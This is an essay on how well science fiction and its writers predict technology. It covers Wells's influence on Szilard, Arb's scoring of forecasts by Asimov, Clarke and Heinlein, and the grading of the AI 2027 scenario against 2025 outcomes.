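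Szilard had read *The World Set Free* about a year earlier, but it is hard to say how much the novel contributed. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* reports that he said he considered the novel mere fiction. He had other motives, including a liking for proving experts wrong and an interest in nuclear energy for space travel. His memory may not be exact, since he told the story twice with slightly different details, according to the BBC's *A Point of View*.

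The novel described a goal, but it gave Szilard no reason to think that anyone could reach it. That reason came from the neutron and the arithmetic of doubling. He still did not know which element would work, and one of his early candidates, beryllium, was wrong. Physicists had good evidence that a chain reaction was possible only after chemists in Berlin had split uranium and experiments in 1939 had shown that each split releases two or more neutrons on average. Szilard recalled that what Wells had predicted then suddenly seemed real to him.

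H.G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* influenced what Leo Szilard did with his idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and arranged for the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. In a passage reproduced in BestRef's *The World Set Free (Spanish Wikipedia)*, he explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H.G. Wells".

Other physicists were harder to convince. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, tells how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about the idea on Szilard's behalf. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Asked what he meant, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked how remote, he said 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if people might die of it. Someone who calls a technology science fiction may privately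 give it a chance large enough to justify precautions, so it helps to ask them for a probability.

Wells's other machines show that it would be unsafe to generalise from his success. In *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), his travellers reach the Moon with cavorite, a material that blocks gravity. If a sheet of cavorite lay on the ground, an engineer could raise a one-kilogram weight 10 metres above it without effort, slide the weight past the sheet's edge and let it fall, releasing 98 joules. She could then slide the weight back over the sheet and repeat the cycle, getting energy from nothing. Conservation of energy allows such a sheet only if sliding the weight back takes at least 98 joules, in which case cavorite would save no energy. Wells's travellers supply no energy for their flight, so a physical barrier rules out the novel's cavorite. The time machine in his 1895 novel faces only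 an apparent barrier.

Wells therefore described one technology that people later built, one that physics forbids and one whose possibility is still undecided. He wrote about all three with equal confidence, so a reader could tell them apart only by checking the physics.

Sounding more scientific did not make a story reliable either. Jules Verne complained that he had sent his characters to the Moon with a gun, whereas Wells had invented a material. But Tsiolkovskiy's objection to guns also applies to Verne's, because passengers reaching escape speed inside the 900-foot gun would have had to survive a force of more than 20,000 times their normal weight.

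### The record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Science fiction writers also make predictions outside their stories. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) scored the non-fiction predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science fiction writers of their time. Karnofsky commissioned the work from Leech's firm, Arb Research, and discussed it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022).

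Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them by computer and by hand for predictions. It took none from their fiction. Contractors marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones.

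The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Author | All predictions correct | Technology only | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

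In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that communications satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

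Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He concluded that thoughtful people can make interesting long-range predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

Critics say the scoring was too generous. If the ambiguous predictions count as misses, the overall scores fall to 35 per cent for Asimov, 40 for Clarke and 28 for Heinlein. Many statements were also too vague to test. The scorers marked one passage correct although it is only a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. They also gave Heinlein credit for predicting that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft, apparently because planes have autopilots. After a reader objected, Arb agreed to change that score to ambiguous, but the reader replied that it should be a complete miss.

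There is also no baseline for how an ordinary informed person would have scored, so it is unclear whether 44 per cent is a good score. The difficulty ratings are meant to deal with this, but the scorers already knew which predictions had come true, and this knowledge can make a successful prediction look obvious or a failed one look reckless.

The choice of writers may have made the results look better too. Clarke was an engineer and futurist as well as a novelist, and Asimov wrote a great deal of popular science. Readers may also be more likely to keep regarding writers as classics if their ideas have aged well.

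Karnofsky used the record to argue that forecasts of transformative AI deserve attention, since the forecasters put in far more work than the three novelists did. He had a stake in this conclusion because his organisation had produced some of those forecasts. Evidence in his article suggests that extra work may not help much. He cites an assessment of *The Year 2000*, a book by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, that judged about 45 per cent of its forecasts accurate. Asimov and Clarke had almost the same scores, though the predictions may not have been equally difficult.

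A hit rate over hundreds of mixed predictions also does not apply to a single extraordinary one, so Asimov's 44 per cent does not mean that any particular claim about AI has a 44 per cent chance of coming true. The record is reasonable evidence against dismissing long-range forecasts altogether, but it cannot show that technologies in stories tend to come true, because Arb did not score any stories.

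### What fiction is good for

Fiction can still help forecasters by suggesting possibilities they haven't considered, even if it provides no reason to believe them. Careful calculation cannot prevent what Clarke called a failure of imagination, because forecasters can only apply it to possibilities that someone has thought of.

Science fiction adds to the list unevenly, though. Writers have described many wars between humans and robots but few futures in which nothing dramatic happens. Yudkowsky thinks the greatest harm of borrowed stories is that they stop people from using their own imaginations. This is a risk for someone who has seen one famous film, but a much smaller one for someone who has read fifty novels that contradict each other.

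Stories also help us explore how people might live with a technology. A novelist writing about a bomb has to decide how governments would behave once several of them had it, which a physicist can ignore when calculating its energy. Wells was wrong about most of the details, but his story helped persuade Szilard to keep his patent secret years before a bomb existed.

When Clarke wanted to show that communications satellites would work, he wrote a technical article rather than a story. The 1945 article gave the height of the orbit and an estimate of the radio power, so engineers could check his plan. He wrongly expected the satellites to be crewed space stations, but this did not affect the calculation.

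### AI 2027 as a gradable scenario

A scenario written as a story can still be testable. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published AI 2027, a detailed narrative in which AI progresses from the systems of 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In an introduction reprinted in *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), they call it their best guess and say it draws on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback.

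Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, an article on Alexander's blog, reviews it. Alexander writes that his co-author got almost everything right, but he also lists errors. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

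The AI 2027 team deliberately included what AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls "concrete, falsifiable predictions". In February 2026 the team compared its figures for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. Nobody could identify Wells's errors in quite this way, because a novel does not show which details its author expected to come true and which he added for the plot.

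At that pace, the scenario's final stage, which takes up all of 2027, would instead run from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The team expects this stage to take longer than the calculation suggests, because it thinks growth in computing power and research staff will slow.

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the predictions are combined. The AI Futures Project got it by averaging over categories of prediction, but the average over individual predictions was 75 per cent and the median was 84 per cent. The team was also assessing its own predictions. It did concede that it had overestimated one of the most important inputs, how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, partly because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

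AI 2027 is still open to much of Yudkowsky's criticism of stories. It describes one narrow path through the future in vivid detail. The chance that everything in it happens is therefore close to zero, but the detail may make it more convincing to readers than a table of probabilities. Many people took the title as a firm prediction, although the authors had presented the date as one of several plausible ones. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published an article to correct common misunderstandings of how its forecasts had changed.
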